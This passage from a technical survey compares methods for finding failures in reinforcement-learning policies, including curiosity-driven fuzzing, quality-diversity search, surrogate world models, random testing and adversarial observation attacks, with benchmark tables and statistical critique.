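He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replace the mixtures with two small neural networks. Their method, CureFuzz, gives the first network random weights and never changes them. It trains the second network to produce the same output as the first on every state that the tests reach. The novelty of an episode is the average squared difference between the two outputs:

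$$i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert T(s_t) - P(s_t) \rVert^2$$

Here *T* is the fixed network, *P* is the trained one and *n* is the number of states. After many episodes on flat ground, *P* closely matches *T* on such states, so the difference between their outputs is small. The difference is usually larger on a state unlike any *P* has trained on.

CureFuzz keeps a surviving mutant if its novelty is above a threshold or if its return is lower than its parent's. It also uses novelty to pick the next parent. Each input in the pool has the score

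$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d$$

where *r* is the return, *i* is the novelty, and *d* is how far apart two episodes end when one starts from a slightly changed copy of the input. The constants α, β and γ set the weights. A low return therefore makes an input more likely to become a parent, which is not the case in MDPFuzz.

He and colleagues ran CureFuzz with and without curiosity on the five models that Pang and colleagues used. The table shows the average number of failures in twelve hours over five runs.

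| Tested model | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 53 | 181 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 367 | 658 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 46 | 268 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52 | 29 | 85 |

Curiosity increased the number of failures found, by 79 percent at the low end and more than sixfold at the high end. The replication found the opposite for the density test. One reason may be that CureFuzz is faster. Its own calculations took at most 0.011 seconds per mutant, while MDPFuzz's took up to 0.985 seconds.

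But without curiosity, CureFuzz found fewer failures than MDPFuzz in four of the five models. This is surprising, because Mazouni and Gotlieb's reward-only search usually matched or beat MDPFuzz. One possible reason is that CureFuzz without curiosity still picks parents by its own formula, which may work badly when one term is missing. The ablation shows that CureFuzz needs curiosity, but not that adding curiosity to MDPFuzz's reward-only search would help as much. The comparison with MDPFuzz is also uncertain, because He and colleagues ran MDPFuzz from the published code in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs.

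To count different kinds of failure, He and colleagues divided the range of each number into equal intervals and counted the cells of the resulting grid that contained a failure. With 100 intervals, CureFuzz's failures in the first CARLA model occupied 89 cells and MDPFuzz's occupied 30. With ten intervals the counts were 30 and 18, and with five they were 10 and 9. CureFuzz found about two and a half times as many failures in total, so at the coarser settings the extra failures mostly landed in cells that already contained one. Its gain in variety in this model was therefore modest, unless small differences count as new kinds of failure.

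### Stopping familiar episodes early

A novelty test can also save time by ending episodes early. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, pauses each episode at fixed checkpoints and compares the states so far with a stored set of reference sequences. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the comparison uses a Siamese network, which processes two inputs in the same way and estimates how similar they are. SeqDivFuzz combines several comparisons in a vote, and if the episode is too similar to the stored sequences, it abandons the episode and moves on to another input.

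Suppose 60 percent of episodes look familiar after a third of their length. Stopping them there cuts the average episode to 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 60 percent of its full length, so the same simulation time allows about 67 percent more tests. Comparing episodes and training the network before the search both take time, which reduces this saving. The search can also miss failures that begin in a familiar way. If a car drives down a well-tested street for eight seconds and then fails to brake for a cyclist, a checkpoint at five seconds might end the episode before the collision.

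### Keeping an archive of different behaviours

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, change how inputs compete for a place. They use quality-diversity search, which looks for the best example of each kind of behaviour. Their main version, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose two measurements that describe what the policy does, and divide their possible values into a grid of 50 by 50 cells.
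2. Run random inputs and place each one in the cell that matches its episode.
3. Pick a stored input, change it slightly and run the policy on the result.
4. Put the new input in its cell if the cell is empty or if its return is lower than that of the input already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tests run out, then collect the failures.

In Lunar Lander, the two measurements are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The search compares an input that leads to a hard landing on the left only with other inputs that do the same. MADRID, the football-testing method, uses a similar archive but compares regret instead of return. Mazouni and colleagues also tested Novelty Search, which looks only for unfamiliar behaviour, regardless of return.

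The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing, using medians over ten runs of 5,000 tests.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | About the same |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

The Lunar Lander result helps explain the tie in the replication. Searches could find the dense regions of failures in this task, and Novelty Search did so without using the return. Unlike MDPFuzz, both methods can use a failing input as a parent. Where failures lie close together, mutating one will often produce another, which may account for much of their lead.

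The result on Taxi differs from that of the replication, in which MDPFuzz beat random testing, possibly because Mazouni and colleagues counted only distinct failures. Taxi's inputs are whole numbers with a small range, so a search that keeps making small changes can easily test the same input twice. If the replication counted such repeats, counting only distinct failures would remove part of MDPFuzz's lead on this task.

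In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found a greater variety of failures than random testing, with failures that filled 189 percent more cells of its grid. In the other two tasks, BipedalWalker and Taxi, there was no significant difference. This measure favours MAP-Elites, because the algorithm's own grid defines which behaviours count as different. Mazouni and colleagues also measured the distance between the final states of the failures. In Lunar Lander, the final states from the archive methods were up to 30 percent closer together than those from random testing. The researchers suggest that the craft first touched down in many places but then hit the same edge of the landscape.

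Novelty Search depended heavily on the choice of measurements. In BipedalWalker, it found up to 90 percent more failures than random testing with one pair of measurements and about 20 percent fewer with another. MAP-Elites varied less, with gains of 11.5 to 30 percent. With either method, the tester has to decide in advance which differences in behaviour matter, which takes some knowledge of the task.

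Mazouni and colleagues argued in 2024 that tests should reveal varied failures instead of as many as possible. In a later article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues call for tests that find many failures and varied ones. No method has yet been shown to do both reliably. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, which method found the most varied failures depended on the task and on how variety was measured.

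## Comparison with random sampling

Random testing is the simplest alternative to all of these searches. If a fraction *p* of inputs leads to failure, one test misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a policy fails 0.5 percent of randomly sampled tests, 200 tests have a 63 percent chance of finding a failure, but if it fails only one in a million, 10,000 tests have just a 1 percent chance.

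If a random test has probability *p* of finding a failure, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is 600 tests if *p* is 1 in 200 and 3 million if *p* is 1 in a million. At the speeds Kang and colleagues reached, 3 million random tests would take about three and a half days in BipedalWalker and more than 20 months in CARLA.

### What a search has to make up for

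A guided search usually runs fewer tests per hour than random testing, because it also has to score inputs, measure novelty or train a model. Its hit ratio has to rise by enough to make up for this. For two methods that run for the same time,

$$\frac{F_{\text{search}}}{F_{\text{random}}} = \frac{n_{\text{search}}}{n_{\text{random}}} \times \frac{h_{\text{search}}}{h_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *F* is the number of failures found, *n* is the number of tests and *h* is the hit ratio.

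If an episode takes a tenth of a second and the search takes another tenth for its own calculations, it runs half as many tests as random testing in the same time. It then needs twice the hit ratio to find the same number of failures. If an episode takes 20 seconds, the same calculations reduce the number of tests by only about 0.5 percent.

### Twelve hours in three environments

Kang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of this kind in July 2026. They ran random testing and five guided methods for twelve hours in each of three environments, and repeated every run five times with different random seeds. They counted only failures that a separate validation policy avoided. They treated two failures as different if the starting states or the sequences of states that followed differed.

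The table shows the average number of failures found. QD is the quality-diversity search, and G-Model is the method based on a generative model.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QD | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

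Random testing came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, ahead of four methods designed to find failures. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did badly partly because they drop inputs from their pools and stopped early when they had none left to mutate, within four hours in MountainCar and within eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found 1,000 failures in every BipedalWalker run. It also started from 1,000 inputs, so its pool may have limited the count.

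Only MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing in all three environments. The next table splits its lead into the two factors from the formula.

| Environment | Hit ratio, random testing | Hit ratio, MDPFuzz | MDPFuzz's tests as a multiple of random testing's | MDPFuzz's failures as a multiple of random testing's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.91% | 1.31% | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| BipedalWalker | 1.81% | 3.32% | 0.81 | 1.49 |
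| CARLA | 6.61% | 15.19% | 0.80 | 1.85 |

MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing entirely because of its higher hit ratio. Kang and colleagues attribute its success largely to its speed, but speed can't explain this lead, because random testing ran 24 to 40 percent more tests. In CARLA, MDPFuzz ran the fewest tests of all six methods and still found the most failures.

Speed helps explain why MDPFuzz beat QD in BipedalWalker. QD had the highest hit ratio there, 5.56 percent, about three times that of random testing. But it ran only 30 percent as many tests as random testing, so it found 9 percent fewer failures. In CARLA, where each test took about 18 seconds, QD ran 91 percent as many tests as random testing and found 24 percent more failures.

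#### How reliable the lead is

MDPFuzz's lead is clear only in BipedalWalker. In CARLA, the standard deviation between its five runs was 55 percent of the average, or about 160 failures, compared with about seven for random testing. If the results are roughly normal, the 95 percent confidence interval for MDPFuzz's true average runs from about 90 to about 490, and random testing's average of 157 is well inside it. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz led by 130 failures, but the standard deviations were about 105 for MDPFuzz and 155 for random testing, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

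Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz found significantly more failures than every other method, but they give only one result for all three environments combined. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired runs. In its usual two-sided form, this test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, so it could not have shown a significant lead in CARLA alone.

The same caution applies to their conclusion that guidance becomes critical as tasks get more complex. QD overtook random testing in CARLA, but its standard deviation there was 68 percent of its average. G-Model's lead of 20 percent was smaller but much steadier, with a standard deviation of 9 percent.

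CARLA was also the environment where random tests failed most often, even though it is the most complex of the three.

#### Which version of MDPFuzz they tested

Kang and colleagues don't say whether their updated version of MDPFuzz included the novelty test. They cite the replication, but its package contains versions with and without the test.

They probably used the reward-only version of MDPFuzz, judging by the number of tests. With the novelty test and the overhead that Mazouni and Gotlieb measured for it, MDPFuzz should have run fewer than half as many tests as random testing in BipedalWalker, but it ran 81 percent as many. A faster implementation of the novelty test could also explain this.

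#### Whether the falling return made the difference

Even if this was the reward-only version, its higher hit ratio might not come from the reward-lowering rule. Small changes to inputs that already fail may produce many more failures, whether or not the changes lower the cumulative reward.

The original pseudocode lets failing starting inputs become parents, and Kang and colleagues' pools probably contained some. At the failure rates they measured beforehand, about 110 of the 10,000 starting inputs would fail in MountainCar, 16 in BipedalWalker, and 7 of the 100 in CARLA.

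Their figures for MountainCar suggest that long chains of mutations mattered little there. They report that MDPFuzz needed about one mutation on average to trigger a failure. It ran about 76 tests per failure, so that average presumably counts only the mutations between a starting input and the failing input derived from it. If so, most failures were direct mutants of starting inputs, and the search had hardly any chance to lower the return step by step.

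A control search could separate the two effects. It would start from the same inputs and make the same kind of changes, but keep mutants at random instead of comparing returns. If it found nearly as many failures as MDPFuzz, comparing returns would be contributing little. None of the six methods in the benchmark is such a control.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

The way Kang and colleagues count failures also favours searches that make small changes, because it treats any two failures as different even if the starting positions differ by a millimetre and the cause is the same. They argue that two similar failures can have different causes, which is possible. For example, a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because its distance estimate was wrong and once because it reacted too slowly.

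A forklift policy might have three separate mistakes, which cause failures on 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 percent of random inputs. A tester who runs 1,000 random tests can expect about 18 failures, with a 94 percent chance that they include at least one from each mistake. A search that settles near the first mistake might find 200 failures in the same number of tests, a hit ratio of 20 percent. That is about 11 times as many failures as random testing finds, but they would reveal only one mistake.

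MountainCar is an extreme case because only the car's starting position varies. The 5,861 failures that MDPFuzz found are therefore all points on one line. Testing a few thousand evenly spaced positions would show where the policy fails, unless some failing stretches are extremely narrow. MDPFuzz found 2 percent more failures than random testing did, but the extra failures have almost no practical value.

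#### Clusters of failures

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters, once by test input and once by what happened in the episode. They first reduced the data to fewer dimensions, then chose the number of clusters according to how well separated the clusters were.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures fell into 2.0 clusters of behaviour on average, and random testing's fell into 6.2. Random testing therefore found a wider range of behaviour with about half as many failures. In the replication, too, random testing's CARLA failures were more scattered than those of either search. The difference was much smaller in BipedalWalker, where the averages were 13.0 clusters for MDPFuzz and 15.8 for random testing.

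The number of clusters is only a rough guide to the number of separate mistakes. Two is the lowest value for any method in any environment, and probably the lowest the procedure can give, so a result of 2.0 may mean that the failures formed one continuous group. Kang and colleagues examined four falls from two BipedalWalker clusters and found that those clusters did correspond to different problems. In one, the robot moved slowly, lost its support and fell forwards. In the other, it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards.

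The number of clusters formed by the test inputs is harder to interpret. Inputs scattered evenly over the whole range don't form separate groups, so random testing can get a low score because it covers the range well. In CARLA, MDPFuzz scored better than random testing, with 4.0 clusters compared with 2.0.

#### Overlap between methods

Kang and colleagues also found that different methods hardly ever made the policy fail from the same starting states. They take this as evidence that the methods explore different regions and reveal different behaviour, and they recommend combining several of them. But when inputs are continuous, two runs of random testing would hardly ever produce the same starting state either, so the lack of shared inputs doesn't show that the failures are different in kind.

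Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained a classifier to recognise BipedalWalker episodes about to end in a fall, using the last 25 steps before each failure that random testing had found. They then tested it on failures from the five other methods. It classified between 93.2 and 99.7 percent of the episodes correctly, whereas always predicting success would have been right 70 percent of the time. Falls found by different methods evidently look much alike near the end, but this is weak evidence that they have the same causes, because the last 25 steps may look similar whether the robot tripped on a stump or misjudged a stair.

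### When only a few dozen tests are possible

A twelve-hour search is practical in a fast simulator. On a physical robot, or in a simulator that takes minutes per episode, a tester may be able to run only 50 tests. If the policy fails in 1 percent of random tests, random testing has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one failure in those 50. A reward-lowering search has barely filled its pool after 50 tests.

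A tester can use a surrogate, a model that predicts the result of a test without running it. The surrogate scores thousands of candidate inputs, and the tester runs only those with the highest predicted risk.

#### Learning from the training log

The training log is a natural source of data for a model that predicts failures. It records thousands of episodes, and a policy usually fails more often early in training, so the log may contain many failures even if the finished policy rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a failure predictor on the policy's training history and used it to decide which inputs to test first.

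*µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to select difficult tests for policies trained with deliberate errors, such as too few training episodes.

INDAGO, the method from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, combines the predictor with a search. *DreamTest* describes the procedure as follows:

1. Take the starting configuration of every training episode, and whether the episode ended in failure.
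2. Train a small neural network to predict the probability of failure from the configuration alone.
3. Start from a recorded failure and change it to raise the predicted probability, using either a genetic algorithm or hill climbing.
4. Run the resulting input in the simulator to check the prediction.

INDAGO-NEXUS, a later version, also searches for varied failures. Neither method uses what happened between the start and the end of a training episode.

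The world model in *DreamTest* learns from those intermediate steps. It predicts the policy's next action, the next observation, the reward, whether the episode ends, and whether the ending is a failure. Given a new input, it feeds its own predictions back in and simulates an episode from start to finish. The score of one simulated episode is

$$s = \sum_t P(\text{episode ends at step } t)\;\hat{y}_t$$

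where *ŷ*ₜ is the predicted probability of failure if the episode ends at step *t*. The method averages this score over several simulated episodes.

For example, the model might predict that an episode has a 10 percent chance of ending at step 1, a 45 percent chance at step 2 and a 45 percent chance at step 3. If the predicted failure probabilities at those steps are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56.

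Simulating the episode helps when the result depends on a long series of decisions. *DreamTest* compared the full model with a version that skipped the simulation and predicted failure directly from the model's internal description of the input. It measured average precision, which is high if failing inputs rank near the top and equals the failure rate if the ranking is random. Without simulation, average precision fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in the driving task DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in a parking task. In Humanoid it fell only from 0.210 to 0.205, perhaps because the robot's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

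#### Results with 50 tests

*DreamTest* gave every method 50 runs in the simulator and repeated each experiment ten times. A failure counted only if its input differed from every failure in the training log, after rounding to four decimal places. In the parking task, random testing and MDPFuzz each found 0.5 new failures on average, MDPFuzz's reward-only version found 0.7, and INDAGO-NEXUS found 5.7.

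The next table covers all three tasks. The failure rates come from rerunning logged inputs with the finished policy, and the expected numbers are 50 times those rates. The last two columns show the best combination of surrogate and search.

| Task | Failure rate | Expected in 50 random tests | Best of random testing and both MDPFuzz versions | Best other surrogate | Best world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
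| Parking | 1.4% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

In Parking and Humanoid, the surrogates found far more failures than would be expected from random testing. The world model's advantage over the other surrogates was smaller, and in Humanoid it was not statistically significant.

Random testing found surprisingly few failures on DonkeyCar. With a failure rate of 12.8 percent, it should find about 6.4 failures in 50 tests, and the chance of finding none is about one in a thousand. Yet random testing and both versions of MDPFuzz averaged fewer than one. All three may have drawn their inputs from an easier distribution than that of the training log, but *DreamTest* doesn't explain the difference. If random testing had found 6.4 failures, the world model would have found about twice as many, and the best other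 surrogate would have done no better than random testing.

These experiments barely test the reward-lowering rule. Each sensitivity score needs an extra run, so filling a pool of 25 would use all 50 runs before MDPFuzz made any mutants. *DreamTest* doesn't specify how the runs were divided, but with so few, MDPFuzz can do little besides random testing, and its results were about the same as random testing's.

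#### What the surrogates cost

The count of 50 runs excludes the training log, which held 5,099 episodes for Parking, 12,000 for Humanoid and 5,779 for DonkeyCar. A developer already has these episodes from training the policy. Without a log, a tester would have to run a similar number of episodes before training the surrogate. In the parking task, 5,099 random tests at a failure rate of 1.4 percent would already find about 71 failures.

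INDAGO needs only the configuration and result of each training episode, while the world model also needs the observations, actions and rewards from every step. The reward-lowering rule needs none of this data, but it needs the return of every test it runs. The surrogates can be used to choose all the tests without any new returns.

The surrogate also takes time to train. The best parking result came from averaging the scores of ten world models, which took about 20 minutes each to train. With a search of 30 to 60 minutes, the total is about four hours if the models are trained one after another. Random testing would need about 1,000 tests to find the same 14.5 failures, which would also take four hours at 14 seconds per test. It would find more failures than the surrogate in the same time if tests were faster, and fewer if they were slower. In the slower case, the surrogate's lead would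 grow if the tester reused the trained models.

A surrogate can also be wrong about inputs unlike those in the log. One way to measure its accuracy is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failing input higher than a randomly chosen passing one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For the parking world model, this probability was 0.82 on inputs similar to the training data, but 0.63 when the car had to park in a space that never appeared as a goal in training. A tester who relies on the surrogate's highest scores could therefore miss failures in the situations the policy practiced least. Random testing avoids this problem if the tester samples from a distribution that includes those situations.

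### Which conditions favour which method

#### How rare the failures are

Random testing is more competitive when failures are frequent. In Kang and colleagues' three environments, between 0.9 and 6.6 percent of random tests failed, so about 330 tests gave at least a 95 percent chance of finding a failure in each. Their benchmark therefore mainly measures how fast a method finds more failures after the first.

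A search can improve more on random testing when failures are rare, but only if the return falls over a much wider region than the failures occupy. Suppose one input in a million fails, and the return decreases towards the failures across a region containing 1 percent of all inputs. A pool of 1,000 random inputs will contain about ten from that region, and the search can start from those and follow the decreasing return. If the region contains only one input in 100,000, there is a 99 percent chance that the pool contains none from it, and the search then has no decrease in return to guide it.

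Neither Kang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues studied failures anywhere near as rare as one in a million. Even at the higher failure rates in Lin and colleagues' study, MDPFuzz clearly beat random testing only in MountainCar. The case for using the reward-lowering rule to find very rare failures is therefore mostly theoretical.

#### How many numbers the input contains

The detection formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, and random tests can still fail often when the input has many dimensions. Kang and colleagues write that random testing becomes less effective in large search spaces, but 6.6 percent of random tests failed with their CARLA input, which has 66 numbers.

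The number of dimensions matters when a failure requires many values to be bad at once. If a robot falls only when each of 15 numbers is in the upper half of its range, a random input fails with probability 1/2¹⁵, or about once in 33,000 tests. If each value in the upper half lowered the return a little, a search that redraws one number at a time and always continues from the input with the lowest return would need about 80 tests on average. MDPFuzz would take longer because it also tests mutations of other inputs, but it could use the same drops in return. If the return stayed the same until all 15 values were in the upper half, neither search would have this advantage over random sampling.

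#### How long each test takes

The results in MountainCar and BipedalWalker suggest that random testing and the reward-only search are the best choices when the simulator is fast. When episodes are slow, quality diversity (QD), generative models and surrogates are more attractive, even if they find only slightly more failures per test.

#### How many tests the tester can afford

If a tester can run only around 50 tests and has the training log, the evidence favours using a surrogate. Without the log, a tester who knows what makes the task hard could use Prior Random Testing. The reward-lowering rule can be effective with several thousand tests, since in the replication it beat random testing in six of seven tasks with 5,000 tests.

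A tester can run a few hundred random tests before choosing between random sampling and search, because MDPFuzz can use the same tests to fill its pool. If these tests regularly find failures, more random tests will find others and probably reveal a wider range of mistakes. If they find none, the tester can compare the returns of the successful episodes. Widely varying returns may help guide the search, but identical returns, as in Cart Pole, are a reason to choose another method.

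## Comparison with adversarial perturbation

Adversarial testing interferes with an episode while the policy is running, whereas random testing and the reward-lowering search change nothing after the episode starts. An attacker may falsify the policy's sensor readings, push the robot, or play against the policy, and any of these can cause a failure from a start that would otherwise be harmless.

### Four ways to lower the same return

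All of these methods try to minimise the tested policy's return, but they change different things. The reward-lowering search looks for

$$\min_{x \in X}\; G_\pi(x)$$

where *X* is the set of valid test inputs and *G*_π(*x*) is the policy's average return from input *x*.

An observation attacker leaves the starting state as it is. Whenever the environment is in state *s*, the attacker shows the policy a false state ν(*s*), which has to come from a permitted set *B*(*s*) of states close to *s*:

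$$\min_{\nu:\ \nu(s)\in B(s)}\; G_\pi(x;\,\nu)$$

Disturbances change the environment itself. If *w*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, such as a gust of wind, and *W* is the set of permitted disturbances, the problem is

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_T\in W}\; G_\pi(x;\,w_1,\dots,w_T)$$

In a game, the tester can also replace the other player. The opponent may follow any policy μ that the rules allow:

$$\min_{\mu}\; G_\pi(x;\,\mu)$$

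The permitted set *B*(*s*) is normally a small range around the true state, so it includes the true state. An observation attacker can therefore choose to change nothing, which gives

$$\min_{\nu}\; G_\pi(x;\,\nu)\;\le\;G_\pi(x)$$

From any given start, the return under the best observation attack is no higher than the return without an attack. The same is true of disturbances if a disturbance of zero is allowed.

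This comparison holds only when both methods start from the same state. For example, a delivery drone that starts in an open field might earn 100 points, and the best attack might lower that to 70. If it starts in a narrow alley, it might earn only 20 without an attack. A search over starting states would find the alley, but an attacker who always starts the drone in the field would not. A tester who combines the two methods and attacks the drone in the alley could lower its return to 20 points or less.

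### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set *B*(*s*), which contains the states the adversary can show the policy in place of the true state *s*. The policy chooses its action from the false state, but the environment computes the reward and the next state from the true one. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a wrong GPS position. The error doesn't change where the car is, but it may cause the car to drive into a wall.

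In their experiments on simulated robots, the attacker could change every number in the observation by up to a limit ε in either direction:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

If the tested policy π stays fixed, the lowest discounted return that an attacker can force from state *s* satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

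π(*a* | *ŝ*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* when it observes *ŝ*, and *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the environment then moves from the true state *s* to *s*′. The part in square brackets is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of later steps.

An optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process satisfies almost the same equation, with a maximum over actions instead of a minimum over false states. Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker treats the policy as part of its environment. The attacker's action is the false state, and its reward is −*r* whenever the policy receives *r*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers this way with the same algorithm that had trained the policies.

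Such an attacker can learn to plan ahead. Suppose a drone normally earns 10 points per step. A false height reading would lower its reward by 3 points on the current step only. A false wind reading would lower it by just 1 point now, but would lead the drone into turbulence that lowers the next step's reward by 20 points. With γ = 0.9, the drone's discounted reward over the two steps is 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16 after the false height reading and 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 after the false wind reading. An attacker that considers only the present reward would choose the false height reading, even though it does less harm overall.

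An attack can succeed even if the policy has learned its task perfectly. Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculated the optimal policy exactly, without a neural network, for a small grid with a target and several traps. By shifting the observed position by one cell, an attacker could make the policy step into a trap repeatedly, although each action was right for the position it observed. A policy that also used its past observations avoided nearly all of the damage. The failures therefore came from relying on a single observation, not from failing to learn how to reach the target.

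### Gradient-based and learned attackers

A gradient-based attacker uses the policy's neural network to calculate how a small change to each number in the observation would affect the chosen action. It then changes the numbers in the most harmful direction. This takes a few extra calculations per step and no training, but the attacker needs access to the network's weights.

Many of these attacks consider only the current action. Others use a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from each action, so they work poorly if its estimates are poor. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains its own critic from recorded episodes of the fixed policy.

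Kang and colleagues describe adversarial testing as often white-box, meaning that it depends on access to the network's internals, which they say makes it slow. A learned attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but training it also takes time. It has to run the policy many times, replace the policy's observations, and receive the true state and the reward at every step.

The table shows the returns that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 for policies trained without a defence. In each task, a simulated robot earns reward mostly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. All attacks on a given task had the same limit ε.

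| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack with an existing critic | RS attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the return by 7 to 34 percent, while the learned attack reduced it by at least 76 percent. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the RS attack left the robots almost standing still, and the learned attack made them move backwards. Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special type of adversarial attack in their testing tool Gimitest, and noise within the limit is one of the attacker's options. But a tester who tried only noise would greatly overestimate how well these policies resist attack.

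A weak attack can also have no effect. In the 2020 experiments, a standard policy for the walking robot Humanoid averaged a return of 5,271 without an attack and 5,648 with random noise. The difference is well within the variation between episodes and doesn't contradict the inequality above, which applies to the best possible attacker and to average returns.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for acting differently in neighbouring states. In HalfCheetah, such a policy earned a reward of 3,028 under the learned attack, but only 3,632 without an attack, about half what the standard policy earned. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that early defences of this kind were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

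#### Results from 2026

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares eight methods for training policies to resist observation attacks. It tests one policy per method and task against 2,328 attackers, each with different settings. Of these, 432 used the RS attack and the other 1,896 were trained with reinforcement learning. Each attacker ran for 1,000 episodes.

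For each task, the table shows the policy with the highest return without an attack and the policy with the highest return under its strongest attack.

| Task | Policy | Return without attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Best without attack | 5,903 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | Best under attack | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | Best without attack | 3,555 | 1,129 |
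| Hopper | Best under attack | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | Best without attack | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker2d | Best under attack | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The HalfCheetah policy that performed best under attack lost only 4 percent of its return, so defences can work well against a large set of attackers. But results depended heavily on the task. In Hopper, even the most resistant policy lost 43 percent. The Walker2d policy with the highest normal return lost 97 percent, although its training method was meant to favour actions that remain good in the worst case.

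These figures may somewhat overstate how well the training methods work, because Andam and colleagues selected the candidate policy from each method that did best under attack. A developer who trained a single policy with the same method might get a less resistant one.

In the 2021 results, the learned attack was strongest in every comparison. In the 2026 results, the RS attack was strongest in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and task, though often by a small margin. This is surprising because Andam and colleagues had already discarded policies that did badly against 40 RS attackers. In theory, the best possible learned attacker is at least as strong as RS, since it could show the policy the same false states. Training therefore didn't produce the best attack in these cases, and even testing with 2,328 attackers doesn't establish the lowest return an attack could cause.

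*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) evaluates gradient-based attacks on Lunar Lander and a motorway driving task, in 192 configurations of attack and defence. The defences process each observation before the policy receives it. Some defences did more harm than the attacks, but smoothing observations over several steps worked consistently well.

The attacks in this tool account for the policy but not for the defence in front of it. An attacker who knew about the smoothing might keep the same error for several steps so that averaging couldn't remove it. *ARB4WM* (2026) points out that, in image classification, the apparent strength of a defence can depend heavily on how researchers test it, and recommends attacks that adapt to the defence.

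### Disturbances and adaptive stress testing

*UACER* (2025) describes a typical disturbance attacker. While one policy learns to control a simulated robot, an adversary learns to make it fail by pushing it with limited force. Both observe the true state. This setup is meant to train a more robust policy, but a tester could train the same kind of adversary against a policy that has already been trained.

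The cap affects whether a failure shows a fault in the policy, because any walking robot will fall over if the push is strong enough. A tester therefore has to choose *W* so that a good policy could still succeed, just as a search over starting states has to avoid unsolvable inputs.

Adaptive stress testing takes the likelihood of disturbances into account. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near-collisions between simulated aircraft that used a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

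$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t)\quad\text{such that the episode ends in failure}$$

Here *p*(*w*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, which may depend on the current state. Adding the logarithms ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

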